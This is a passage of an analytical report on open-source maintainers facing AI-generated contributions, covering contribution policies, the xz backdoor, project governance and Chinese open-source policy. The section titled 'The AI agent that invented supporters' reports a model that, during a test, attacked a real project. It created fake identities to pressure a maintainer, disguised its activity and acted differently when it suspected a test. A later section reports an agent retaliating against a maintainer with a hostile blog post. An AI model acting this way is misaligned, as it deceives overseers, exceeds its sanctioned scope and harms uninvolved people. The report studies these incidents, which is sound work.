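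These motives are guesses. A beginner might fix spelling because it seems a safe place to start, and projects used to recommend starting there. But the incentive exists, and contribution scores that give points for opening a pull request add to it. Security reports have a similar incentive, because the public notice of a flaw names the person who found it. Neil's project now sometimes declines to issue notices for minor flaws.

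### Disclosure rules and bans

Many projects have responded by writing AI policies. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found 118 such policies among 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. About half (51%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required a person to review and understand the work.

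A follow-up study of 281 policies, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9% forbade it. The earlier study counted policies that only discouraged AI as restrictive, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that projects are becoming more tolerant. Almost twice as many policies forbid AI-written comments and replies as forbid AI-written code.

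Projects ask contributors to disclose AI use so that reviewers know what to check more closely, but this works only if contributors are honest. The data-transfer project curl added a question about AI use to its form for security reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, people answered truthfully for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used AI.

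AI rules can also penalize honest contributors. De Icaza sent the game engine Godot a small fix that de Icaza's team had tested in its own product, and disclosed the use of AI. Godot rejected it under its AI rules. The team has 60 to 80 such improvements and now keeps them in its own copy of the code. Godot may still be right to have a strict rule, since it receives far more pull requests than SwiftTerm and can't investigate each sender. But the rule also makes it lose fixes, and someone who hadn't disclosed using AI might have got the same change merged.

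*Human Responsible*, a template policy from AI Contribution Policies (2026), takes the opposite approach and forbids contributors to mention AI tools. Contributors may use any tools in private, but must write every message themselves and be able to explain each line of code. Nobody has to answer questions about AI, but maintainers may automatically close a pull request from someone who mentions using it. If a contributor doesn't mention AI, maintainers have to guess whether it was used, and under the template "suspicion is enough" to close the request.

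Maintainers can wrongly suspect a contributor of using AI. One maintainer at EuroPython told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, and the contributor answered that they had written it the night before. A ban on AI likewise catches some people who didn't use it, along with those who admit to using it or make it obvious. Bans on AI-written messages also especially burden people who need help with English, though a few policies make an exception for translation. A ban does save time, because a maintainer can cite the rule and close the request without arguing about the code.

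Projects also ban people. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures in the policies, of which 91 were closing requests with little or no review and 39 were banning or blocking the sender. Curl found that a banned reporter could return with a new account the next day. The terminal program Ghostty keeps a public list of people who send slop and blocks them from contributing again. Other projects may use the list too. This makes a new account less useful to someone who wants to build up a record under one name, but one maintainer's mistake could also get an innocent person blocked from several projects.

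### Limits on open requests

In June 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit the number of pull requests that a person without write access can have open in a repository (GitHub, 2026). A contributor who reaches the limit must close a pull request or wait for one to be merged before opening another. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August GitHub began letting organisations set one limit for all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

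The limit applies regardless of quality and mainly makes contributors choose which changes they most want reviewed. It can hold back a good contributor whose earlier requests have waited months for a reviewer, so it works best in projects that respond quickly or keep their list of exemptions up to date.

A cap helps most when a few people send many requests. If 5 people sent the 40 requests in the earlier example, a cap of 2 each would leave at most 10 open at a time, but it would change nothing if 40 people sent one each. The flagged requests that Raskin and colleagues collected look more like the second case, since they came from 1,074 people, most of whom had only one. These counts exclude unflagged requests from the same people, so a cap might have stopped somewhat more than they suggest.

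GitHub reports favourable comments from three projects. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent, says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Eager users had been sending the package manager Homebrew many near-identical requests, and its maintainer says the limit keeps these at a level the project can handle. GitHub chose which comments to publish and gives no figures from before and after the limit. It is considering controls for people who send requests to hundreds of repositories at once, which a limit in each repository can't prevent.

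### What happened when curl stopped paying

Curl tried removing the incentive by ending its payments for reports of security flaws. The programme began in 2019 and worked well for years, with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. But the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

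Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for at least half an hour each, and sometimes three hours. With 20 reports for every real flaw, that is at least 30 hours of work per flaw. The reporting site HackerOne lowers the reputation of people whose reports are invalid, but someone with a new account has little reputation to lose. Stenberg also considered charging a fee and decided against it, partly because it would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

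Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell sharply. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub's system lacked features it needed. The number of reports then rose again, but their quality was better than before. According to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos*, the share that described real vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%, although nearly every report showed signs of AI use.

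Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty, since other large open-source projects improved in the same way. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments may well have reduced the number of bad reports in February, but curl changed sites at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Money also can't fully explain the original rise in bad reports, because other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no comparable rise.

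Good reports are a heavy burden too. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), written a few months later, describes curl receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. Filters for slop can't reduce this work, because the reports deserve an answer. Curl needs more people, and Stenberg asks companies that use it to pay for them.

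### Scores and vouching

Maintainers can also choose whose work to read first. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, previous contributors, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, and to requests that another contributor has approved. Lamb helps maintain the data-processing library Apache DataFusion, where some contributors have sent more than ten requests in a day. Lamb used to put newcomers first, but found that long-standing contributors then waited weeks for an answer.

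An experimental tool called *Contributor Score* automates this kind of judgement. It gives each GitHub user up to 100 points:

- 30 for the share of their pull requests that maintainers accepted
- 20 for the age of the account
- 15 for the number of contributions
- 15 for the variety of repositories
- 10 for social proof
- 10 for recent activity

The tool deducts up to 20 points from the score for suspicious patterns, such as a new account with many rejections. According to the tool's own page, the score penalises legitimate newcomers, people can game it, and someone with a great profile can still send spam.

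The weights leave the score open to serious gaming. Someone who uses AI to fix spelling mistakes in 50 repositories, and gets most of the fixes merged, will do well on acceptance, number and variety, which together carry 60 of the 100 points. A student with a new account and one excellent fix will score badly. The person who sent Neil the three corrections had an account at least seven years old, so a check on account age alone would have let them through. The tool's page reports no test of whether the score predicts good work.

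Vouching relies on personal trust instead of past activity. Raskin and colleagues mention projects that require someone to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. Ghostty is one such project. A vouch is harder to mass-produce than a record of merged spelling fixes, though a patient attacker could still earn one. Vouching wrongly excludes people who don't know anyone in the project, who are often in another country or new to the field. Nobody seems to have measured how many good contributors give up at this point, or how much slop vouching prevents.

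### Closed projects and maintainers' own agents

Some projects have stopped accepting outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two, the drawing tool tldraw and the AI agent framework Flue. Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. Users can still report bugs and suggest solutions, but the maintainers have their own agents write the code.

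Preferring a good bug report to a stranger's patch makes more sense than it would have five years ago. Code took more work to write then, and a patch saved maintainers that work. An engineer at the software company Vercel argues that if an agent can write the same patch from the report, the report is the valuable part, and maintainers may prefer code from an agent whose habits they know. Vercel's team trusts an agent with a fixed set of instructions because they can see how well that agent has handled similar bugs before.

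Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in late June 2026. The company set up separate agents to reproduce a bug, fix it and review the fix, with a person making the final decision to merge. After four weeks, Vercel said, the agents were writing 25–35% of merged pull requests and closing 70–80% of issues. The figures are the company's own, and an issue can be closed without being solved, so it would help to know how many users came back with the same problem. Astro, a web framework with a similar system, sensibly asks the person who reported a bug to confirm that the fix works before a maintainer looks at it.

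A maintainer can also keep accepting outside code and use agents only to review it. De Icaza runs two AI reviews on each pull request before reading it closely. The reviews often find design flaws and unwanted side effects that would take hours to trace by hand, and de Icaza then explains the problem to the contributor or fixes the code. De Icaza pays for the reviews personally, which a volunteer with 40 pull requests a week might not be able to afford.

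### Judging the sender or the change

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt various measures. The right-hand column below shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Measure | What it depends on | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | The change | 73% |
| Closing requests with obvious warning signs | Mostly the change | 71% |
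| Asking contributors to show they understand their work | Both | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | The sender's honesty | 63% |
| Flagging by account age, request size and similar signals | Mostly the sender | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | The change | 48% |
| Verified identity or endorsement | The sender | 39% |

Respondents described what they expect to do, not what has worked, and people already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The ranking also depends on how easy each measure is to adopt, because most projects already have tests and few can check identities. Still, most of these practitioners would rather tighten their tests than check contributors' identities.

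Curl's pull requests never became a serious problem, even while its security reports did, because about 200 automatic jobs check each change and no person needs to look until they pass. The project had no such test for a long, plausible report of a security hole. Tests also don't show whether a feature is worth having, and De Icaza warns that coding agents tend to take the shortest path to passing a test without considering the rest of the program.

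Judging the change is fairer to newcomers, because a first contribution has the same chance as anyone else's. But beginners often send rough work, and a failed test teaches them less than a patient reviewer would. Maintainers used to learn from a beginner's mistakes what the person had misunderstood. In the mailing-list discussions that Afroz and colleagues read, one mentor complained that AI now hides this. Lamb notices the same problem in replies to review comments, which often arrive within minutes and read as though the contributor had pasted them from a chatbot. For the same reason, a written explanation is weaker proof of understanding than one might expect from the 67% in the table.

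Judging the sender shuts newcomers out more directly, because they need a record to get the reviews that would build one. Lamb accepts this and expects motivated people to find a way. Lamb also argues that open source matters less as a place to learn, because AI tools now teach programming faster than overworked maintainers can. That may be true of programming, but projects also need to recruit people to replace departing maintainers, and AI tutoring doesn't do that. Afroz and colleagues point out that the damage would be slow, since a project can look healthy for years while fewer people are learning to run it. They have no data yet on whether this is happening.

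The evidence favours testing the change first and using the sender's history only to decide whose work to read sooner, because a newcomer with a good fix then waits longer but isn't turned away. In a busy project that wait could still become endless, so maintainers could set aside some review time for newcomers. In the example with 20 hours a week, 2 hours would be enough to review changes from 4 first-time contributors, chosen at random from those whose changes passed the tests.

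## Trust, write access and who controls a project

A stranger's pull request carries little risk because a maintainer can always refuse it. Giving someone permission to merge changes without asking is much riskier. Volunteers on a project have often never met, so they decide who gets this permission based mostly on each person's past work.

### From contributor to release manager

The names of the roles vary, but projects usually divide the powers like this:

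| Role | What the person can do | Who grants it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Open issues and pull requests | Nobody; anyone can start | Maintainers, by blocking the account |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject other people's changes, sometimes only in one part of the code | Maintainers | Maintainers |
| Maintainer | Merge changes into the official version | Existing maintainers, or the company that runs the project | Other maintainers, or the owner of the project's account |
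| Release manager | Build, sign and publish the package that users install | Maintainers or the owner | Whoever controls the publishing account |

Write access is permission to change the official files, and maintainers need it to merge. Permission to publish releases is separate and can be more dangerous. Anyone watching the repository can see a suspicious merge, but most users install a ready-made package and never compare it with the repository.

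Contributors usually take on responsibility gradually. Someone whose fixes need few corrections starts reviewing other people's, and after some months the maintainers offer write access. Large projects tend to have a written procedure for this. In a small project, a single volunteer may do all the jobs and hand them over one by one to whoever helps most.

### How the xz attacker became a maintainer

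An attacker took advantage of this kind of informal promotion at xz Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and largely alone. The main steps, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), were:

1. **Small fixes.** In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches.
2. **Pressure.** From April 2022, accounts under other names complained about delays and urged Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project, mentioned long-term mental health issues, and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The people complaining were probably inventions of the attacker.
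3. **Access.** By the end of 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes directly, which a co-maintainer could do without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) reported. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time.
4. **Preparation.** Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports from an automated bug-finding service, then turned off its testing of a feature that the backdoor would later use.
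5. **Backdoor.** In February 2024 Jia Tan added the malicious code and published it in version 5.6.0.

The backdoor's code was inside binary files that looked like samples for testing compression. The release package also contained an altered build script, which extracted the code and put it into the library. This script wasn't in the public repository, but release packages often include extra files, so it didn't look odd. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads xz indirectly, and the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those machines. The backdoor had reached test versions of Fedora and Debian by March 2024, when Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using too much processing power and investigated.

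*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attacker's 2.6 years on the project from commits, emails and GitHub records. Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022, then did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations, the build system and automated tests. Maintainers are usually glad of help with these jobs, but the jobs gave the attacker control over how the project tested and packaged its code.

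### What a good record doesn't prove

A contribution score would have accurately measured Jia Tan's past activity and rated it highly, but it couldn't have revealed the motive. The attacker wrote more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). If these had all been merged pull requests, they would have earned 4,000 points under CESA's sample weights. A closer look at quality wouldn't have helped much either, since, as *Beneath the Mask* (2025) points out, most of Jia Tan's legitimate-looking work is still in the xz code.

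A trustworthy person's account can also become dangerous if someone steals its credentials. In September 2025 a self-replicating program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, the worm used it to release infected versions of the developer's own packages, and people who installed those could spread it further. It infected hundreds of packages this way. The developers had done nothing malicious, and the theft would not have changed their contribution scores.

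Researchers might look for warning signs in contribution data, but attackers like Jia Tan are so rare that false alarms are a serious problem. If one contributor in 100,000 is an attacker, a detector that catches every attacker but also flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. Checking identities is another option. Participants at a government meeting on software security, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), considered it important to know who develops the software they use. An identity check might have deterred Jia Tan, whose real name nobody has established, but it wouldn't stop someone who steals a verified developer's token.

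### Limiting what one account can do

A project can reduce the harm from misplaced trust by ensuring that no single account can both change the code and publish it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes several such controls in response to the xz backdoor, including review by more than one person, checks on where code came from, and a public log of every signature.

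With two-person review, the server blocks a change from being merged until someone other than its author approves it. Collin would then have had to approve Jia Tan's test files. That might not have been enough, because a reviewer can't read binary files like ordinary code. In the same month, someone disabled a security feature in xz with a tiny typing error. The records list Collin as the committer of that change, so Collin may have missed the error, although the attacker could have forged the name. An attacker can also approve their own work from a second account if the project trusts both. And a project with only one active maintainer can't use two-person review until it finds or pays another.

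Narrow permissions give each person or program only the access that a task requires. A translation maintainer doesn't need permission to publish releases, and neither does an automated job that tests strangers' pull requests. Narrow permissions would have slowed the Shai-Hulud worm considerably. If a developer has 50 packages, a worm can do far more with a stolen token that works for all of them indefinitely than with one that works for a single package and expires within an hour.

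A release can carry a digital signature that only the holder of a private key can produce. Users check it to confirm that the package came from the key holder and that nobody has altered it since. This protects them if someone breaks into the download site, but not if the key holder is the attacker, as Jia Tan was. A public log of signatures helps if someone steals and uses a maintainer's key, because the maintainer can spot a release they didn't make.

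Reproducible builds let outsiders check that a published package matches its source code. The project fixes details that normally vary, such as the compiler version and time stamps, so that the same source code produces an identical file each time. Several people then build it independently and compare the results. If the published file differs from theirs, something other than the source code has got into it.

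For xz, this would have worked only if people had built from the public repository. Anyone who built from the release package would have run the same altered script, so their results would have matched but contained the backdoor. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on 28 March 2024, the day before Freund's public warning.

### The AI agent that invented supporters

In July 2026 an AI model used some of the same tactics as the xz attacker without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. According to AISI's *Incident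 Report*, when someone publicly challenged the pull request, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team discovered the incident by noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent also left accounts and files on GitHub that agents in later runs found and used.

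The test conditions made this more likely. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the model overstepped in some runs with correct instructions as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

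Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might simply have made a mistake. In October AISI (2026) summarised its research into this possibility in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the model's own summary of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions it still attacked in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

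Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the others exceeded 8%. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models had rates of 1% or less, but they suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

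When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason stated in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, not the harm. In one example, it couldn't get past GitHub's check against automated sign-ups. Such obstacles give projects some protection, though probably less as models improve. The maintainer in the real incident also had an advantage over Collin, because the agent's accounts had no long record of good work. An agent that spent months sending useful fixes first would be harder to refuse.

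### Retaliation against a matplotlib maintainer

Maintainers who refuse a pull request can also face personal attacks. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, built on the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

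Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every code contribution. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken to make it, so that a newcomer could learn from doing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link to its blog instead of reading the full discussion.

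The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. Their usual instruction about GitHub comments was "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and nobody has published the agent's full logs. In any of these cases, the maintainer had to deal with a public attack while the person responsible for the agent stayed anonymous.

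A maintainer who works alone is an easy target for this kind of pressure. It helps if several people share the decision to reject a change and reply in the project's name.

### Company, maintainers or foundation

The people who can grant and remove write access answer to whoever controls the project. Meta started the machine-learning library PyTorch and controlled it until September 2022, then transferred it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation also launched the Agentic AI Foundation with three projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data; Block's agent, goose; and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

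| | One company | A group of maintainers | A foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PyTorch under Meta | xz Utils | PyTorch since 2022; the Agentic AI Foundation's projects |
| Who appoints decision-makers | The company, directly or through its staff | Existing maintainers | Maintainers choose technical leaders; paying members are represented on a board that controls the budget |
| Who owns the name | The company | Often whoever registered it | Normally the foundation |
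| Who pays the staff | The company | Often nobody | Members' fees pay the foundation's staff; employers pay most of the engineers |

PyTorch has maintainers for individual parts of the code, core maintainers for the whole project, and a lead core maintainer with the final say. It gives these roles to individuals, not companies, so people can keep them when they change jobs. The Agentic AI Foundation leaves technical decisions to each project, while its board decides how to spend money and which projects to admit.

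When a foundation holds a project's name, the company that donated it can't take it back, which should make that company's competitors more willing to contribute. Donating also suits the donor. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) examines 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation to classify the commercial incentives behind them. But a company that employs most of a project's engineers still has a great deal of influence after giving up the name, because it can assign them to other work.

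Who owns a project's name and web address can also matter in an emergency. Jia Tan had gained control of the xz web page, but Collin still owned its address and could point that address back to a safe site.

### Who comes back to contribute

Control by a company doesn't necessarily keep outsiders away. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) studied 15 open-source agent frameworks, including three from Microsoft and two from the company LangChain (LangGraph and a framework also called LangChain). They checked whether people who first contributed within 180 days of a project's launch came back.

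| Framework | Early contributors | With signs of a link to the host company | Contributed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 80 | 58% | 69% within 150 days |
| Microsoft Semantic Kernel | 210 | 42% | 68% within 360 days |
| LangChain | 569 | 1.2% | About 45% within 360 days |

Microsoft's percentages are higher, but many of those contributors were probably contributing as part of their jobs. The 69% for Agent Framework could mean that all 46 people linked to Microsoft returned and only 9 of the other 34 did. LangChain kept about 256 people, almost none of whom seem to have worked for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they returned because their own software depended on LangChain. Of the 590 people who contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation, 82.5% had contributed to LangChain.

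This study's measure of "retention" is generous, since a contributor counts as retained after one further commit or pull request, even if they then leave for good. The company links come from public profiles and email addresses, which miss employees who don't list their employer. The sample also favours frameworks that survived until 2026.

A company can also change a project's direction without outside contributors being able to stop it. Microsoft combined ideas from its Semantic Kernel and AutoGen frameworks in Agent Framework, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably drew contributors away from Semantic Kernel. People who disagree with such a decision can leave and develop their own copy of the code, known as a fork, whoever controls the original. The licence allows this but doesn't give them the original name, website or publishing accounts, so they have to persuade users to follow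 them. Some of AutoGen's original developers left in November 2024 and continued their fork as AG2.

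## Why governments promote open AI development

Governments promote open AI in pursuit of seven aims: technological independence, faster adoption, competition, skills, scientific scrutiny, access for poorer countries and international influence. Their concern for independence includes who controls an open project when their industries depend on it and its maintainers live abroad. Officials tend to mention several aims together, but each depends on a different effect of openness, and a country can do well on one while making no progress on another.

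### What openness should achieve

Openness should speed up adoption because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, train it further and keep its data private, often without paying for a licence. The display maker BOE gave these reasons for building a factory inspection system on a Chinese open model, in an August 2026 edition of *Focus Interview*, a programme on the state broadcaster CCTV. The reasons are plausible, but the programme didn't compare BOE with a manufacturer that had chosen a closed model.

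Openness should also increase competition, since several companies can host the same weights and undercut one another's prices. *Qiushi* (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, argues that small firms in developing countries can't afford to train a large model or to keep paying the leading closed developers. But hosts compete only in running models, and users still depend on the few developers who train the most popular ones.

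Open weights give users some independence from suppliers, who cannot switch off weights that have already been downloaded but can still refuse to publish the next version. Copies of software also give only partial independence, because someone has to maintain them. Wu Yanjun, head of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, says that China has more and more open-source contributors but not significantly more say over core projects (Zhao Yutong, 2026, *Students Become "Mentors"*).

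The institute is trying to change this by training students. Its programme, Summer of Open Source, follows the model of Google's Summer of Code, in which Wu took part as a doctoral student in 2005. Projects set the tasks, and experienced contributors guide the students. The institute looks for tasks in important software that lacks Chinese maintainers, which Wu calls "dark spots". By 2025 the programme had drawn 12,257 students from 1,026 universities, and they had solved 2,794 practical problems. These figures show that the students did useful work, but not how much the programme taught them, because keen and able students are more likely to apply. A better test would compare successful applicants with similar ones who narrowly missed a place, and check how many in each group were still contributing two years later.

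Scientific scrutiny is the benefit with the most direct evidence. Yu and colleagues needed an open release to test attribution methods on a Qwen model, and a study of memorisation in Olmo also depended on one. But most releases leave out the training data, which the Olmo study needed too.

An open model can be a cheap starting point for poorer countries. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist, used Qwen to build Sunflower, which gives Ugandan farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). This is good evidence that open weights can help a developer with little money, but Xinhua doesn't report whether the advice raised harvests or incomes.

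The largest open models are much harder to use in this way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them all in memory would take at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few farming projects could run such models without outside help, even though the weights may be free.

A country's international influence should grow as foreign developers get used to its models and build products on them. CCTV, citing a spring 2026 review by the largest model-sharing site, reported that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads worldwide, more than American ones. Lambert and Brand's independent figures also show Qwen far ahead in downloads. Chinese models are therefore popular, but that doesn't necessarily give China influence over a foreign government's decisions, or even over a foreign company that can switch to another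 model next year.

### One sentence on contributions

China's national policy appears in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which the Council, China's cabinet, released on 26 August 2025. It takes the form of "opinions", which are instructions to ministries and provincial governments that leave most of the detail to them. Section 11, on open source, is four sentences long, and only the second deals with contributions. It has three parts:

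- Government bodies should "establish and improve" ways to evaluate and reward contributions to open-source AI.
- The Council encourages universities to count these contributions towards students' course credit.
- It also encourages them to count the contributions when they recognise the achievements of staff.

The other three sentences call for new ways for companies and universities to use open source, projects with international influence, and support for communities that share models, tools and datasets.

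The section doesn't define what counts as a contribution or adopt a scoring method, although CESA had published its contributor assessment standard two years earlier. It also doesn't set a budget or deadline, or name a responsible agency. Universities can therefore try different methods, but they can also do nothing, because the Council only encourages them to act.

In Section 8, the State Council is more ambitious about data, encouraging people to explore compensating data suppliers and sharing revenue with them according to the value they contribute. But for large language models, no method of measuring that value is reliable enough to divide the money fairly.

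The Council also wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents based on closed models count toward these targets, so China could meet them without any contribution from open source.

### Targets in Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing and Shanghai both publicised open-source plans in December 2025. The table compares their main targets, as given in Shanghai's *Implementation Plan for Strengthening the Open-Source System* (2025) and in Yang Na's report on Beijing.

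| | Beijing, 2026–2028 | Shanghai, by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 with international influence, and 30 leading domestic ones, of which at least 10 in AI | More than 200 of high quality |
| Communities | No number reported | 1 or 2 with international influence |
| Developers | No number reported | More than 3 million |
| Commercial results | 100 industry models in use | 100 companies with open-source businesses |

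Shanghai's plan follows the State Council's sentence on contributions most closely. The city will explore counting open-source work in student prizes, job recommendations and the assessment of research teams and academic disciplines. Open-source work may also count towards a recommendation for postgraduate study, which lets a student skip the national entrance examination. The plan encourages city-owned companies to treat such work as an important consideration when they decide on promotions and professional titles.

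A postgraduate place matters far more to most students than a few marks in one course. To win one, able students might spend a year on a difficult project, but many others might send trivial pull requests to famous projects. Maintainers already complain about people who contribute mainly to improve their CVs. Universities could discourage such contributions by asking each candidate in an interview to explain one or two substantial ones, instead of counting merged pull requests. Wang Zhe, a third-year student who became a mentor in Summer of Open Source, told Zhao Yutong that the experience had helped in interviews for further study, so some admissions panels already take an interest in such work.

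Shanghai clearly wants to be independent of foreign open-source platforms. The city planned to open a platform for overseas users in 2026, the first of its kind in China, according to *Shanghai Unveils Plan for China's First Open-Source Platform Targeting Global Users* (Jin, 2025). *Shanghai to Launch Global Open-Source Hub* (Zhu, 2025) describes it as an alternative to developer communities that American companies dominate. Shanghai also wants complete backups of important open-source AI projects. A backup would keep the code available if a foreign site blocked Chinese users, but it wouldn't secure the help of the foreign developers who maintain the code.

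Numerical targets let the public check whether a city did what it promised, but they can also reward activity over use. An official could reach the target of 200 projects faster by splitting large ones into several repositories, and the target of 3 million developers by signing up people who never contribute. Jimmy Song, a cloud software specialist who has compared the two plans, fears that targets for "star" and "internationally influential" projects will encourage packaging and short-term hype. Song writes in *AI Infra Open Source in China* that earlier Chinese efforts to promote open source through foundations and associations often left a large gap between impressive counts and a healthy community.

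Shanghai's economy and information technology commission was early to use such counts, in its 2025 call for open-source AI communities and products. To apply, a general community needed at least 10,000 registered developers and a specialised one needed 1,000. A model or dataset needed 10,000 downloads across all sites, a total that automated tests alone could reach. The commission also asked for documentation, practical results and good feedback, which are harder to fake. But a useful dataset for a rare disease might never get 10,000 downloads, and its makers then couldn't submit this other evidence.

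Song would judge the plans after three years by whether other projects had adopted shared standards, whether security checks had become a public service, and whether core maintainers could earn a living. These are better measures than the number of projects, though they take longer to collect. A city could start with maintainers' pay, for example by publishing how many of its chosen projects employ at least two maintainers.

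### What universities have changed

In December 2025, 17 universities and eight companies and research institutions formed an AI alliance under the guidance of China's education ministry. Its members include Tsinghua University, Huawei and Tencent, and one of its aims is an open-source AI community. *New AI alliance to foster open-source tech network* (Zou, 2025) reports that Li Luming, Tsinghua's president, wants the universities to supply data and places to try out AI, and the companies to supply models and computing power. The alliance also wants schools and universities to use more domestic computing power.

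This could help students get the computers they need to work on large models and help staff get data they are allowed to use, neither of which course credit can provide. The alliance's five committees deal with education, research, engineering, ethics and international cooperation, but Zou reports no plans for common rules on credit or promotion. Without such rules, each university has to decide how much a merged pull request or a well-made dataset should count.

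Long-standing promotion criteria may make it harder for staff to gain recognition for open-source work. Zhang Duanhong (2026), a higher education researcher at Tongji University, writes in *China Science Daily* that papers in top journals and national research grants still count most in promotions, despite years of official documents against judging people by papers alone. Zhang's article is about academic work in general and doesn't mention open source. But if Zhang is right, a lecturer who spends a year maintaining a widely used library still takes a considerable career risk, even though the State Council encourages such work.

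Zhang proposes that candidates present a few important results, say what they personally did and supply evidence that others can check. Companies and public bodies that used the work would help judge it. A major contribution that passed this review could be enough for promotion on its own. This would suit open-source maintainers because it doesn't depend on a public record of every action. The review would take a committee much longer than counting papers, which is probably one reason committees still count them.

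### The Wuzhen initiative

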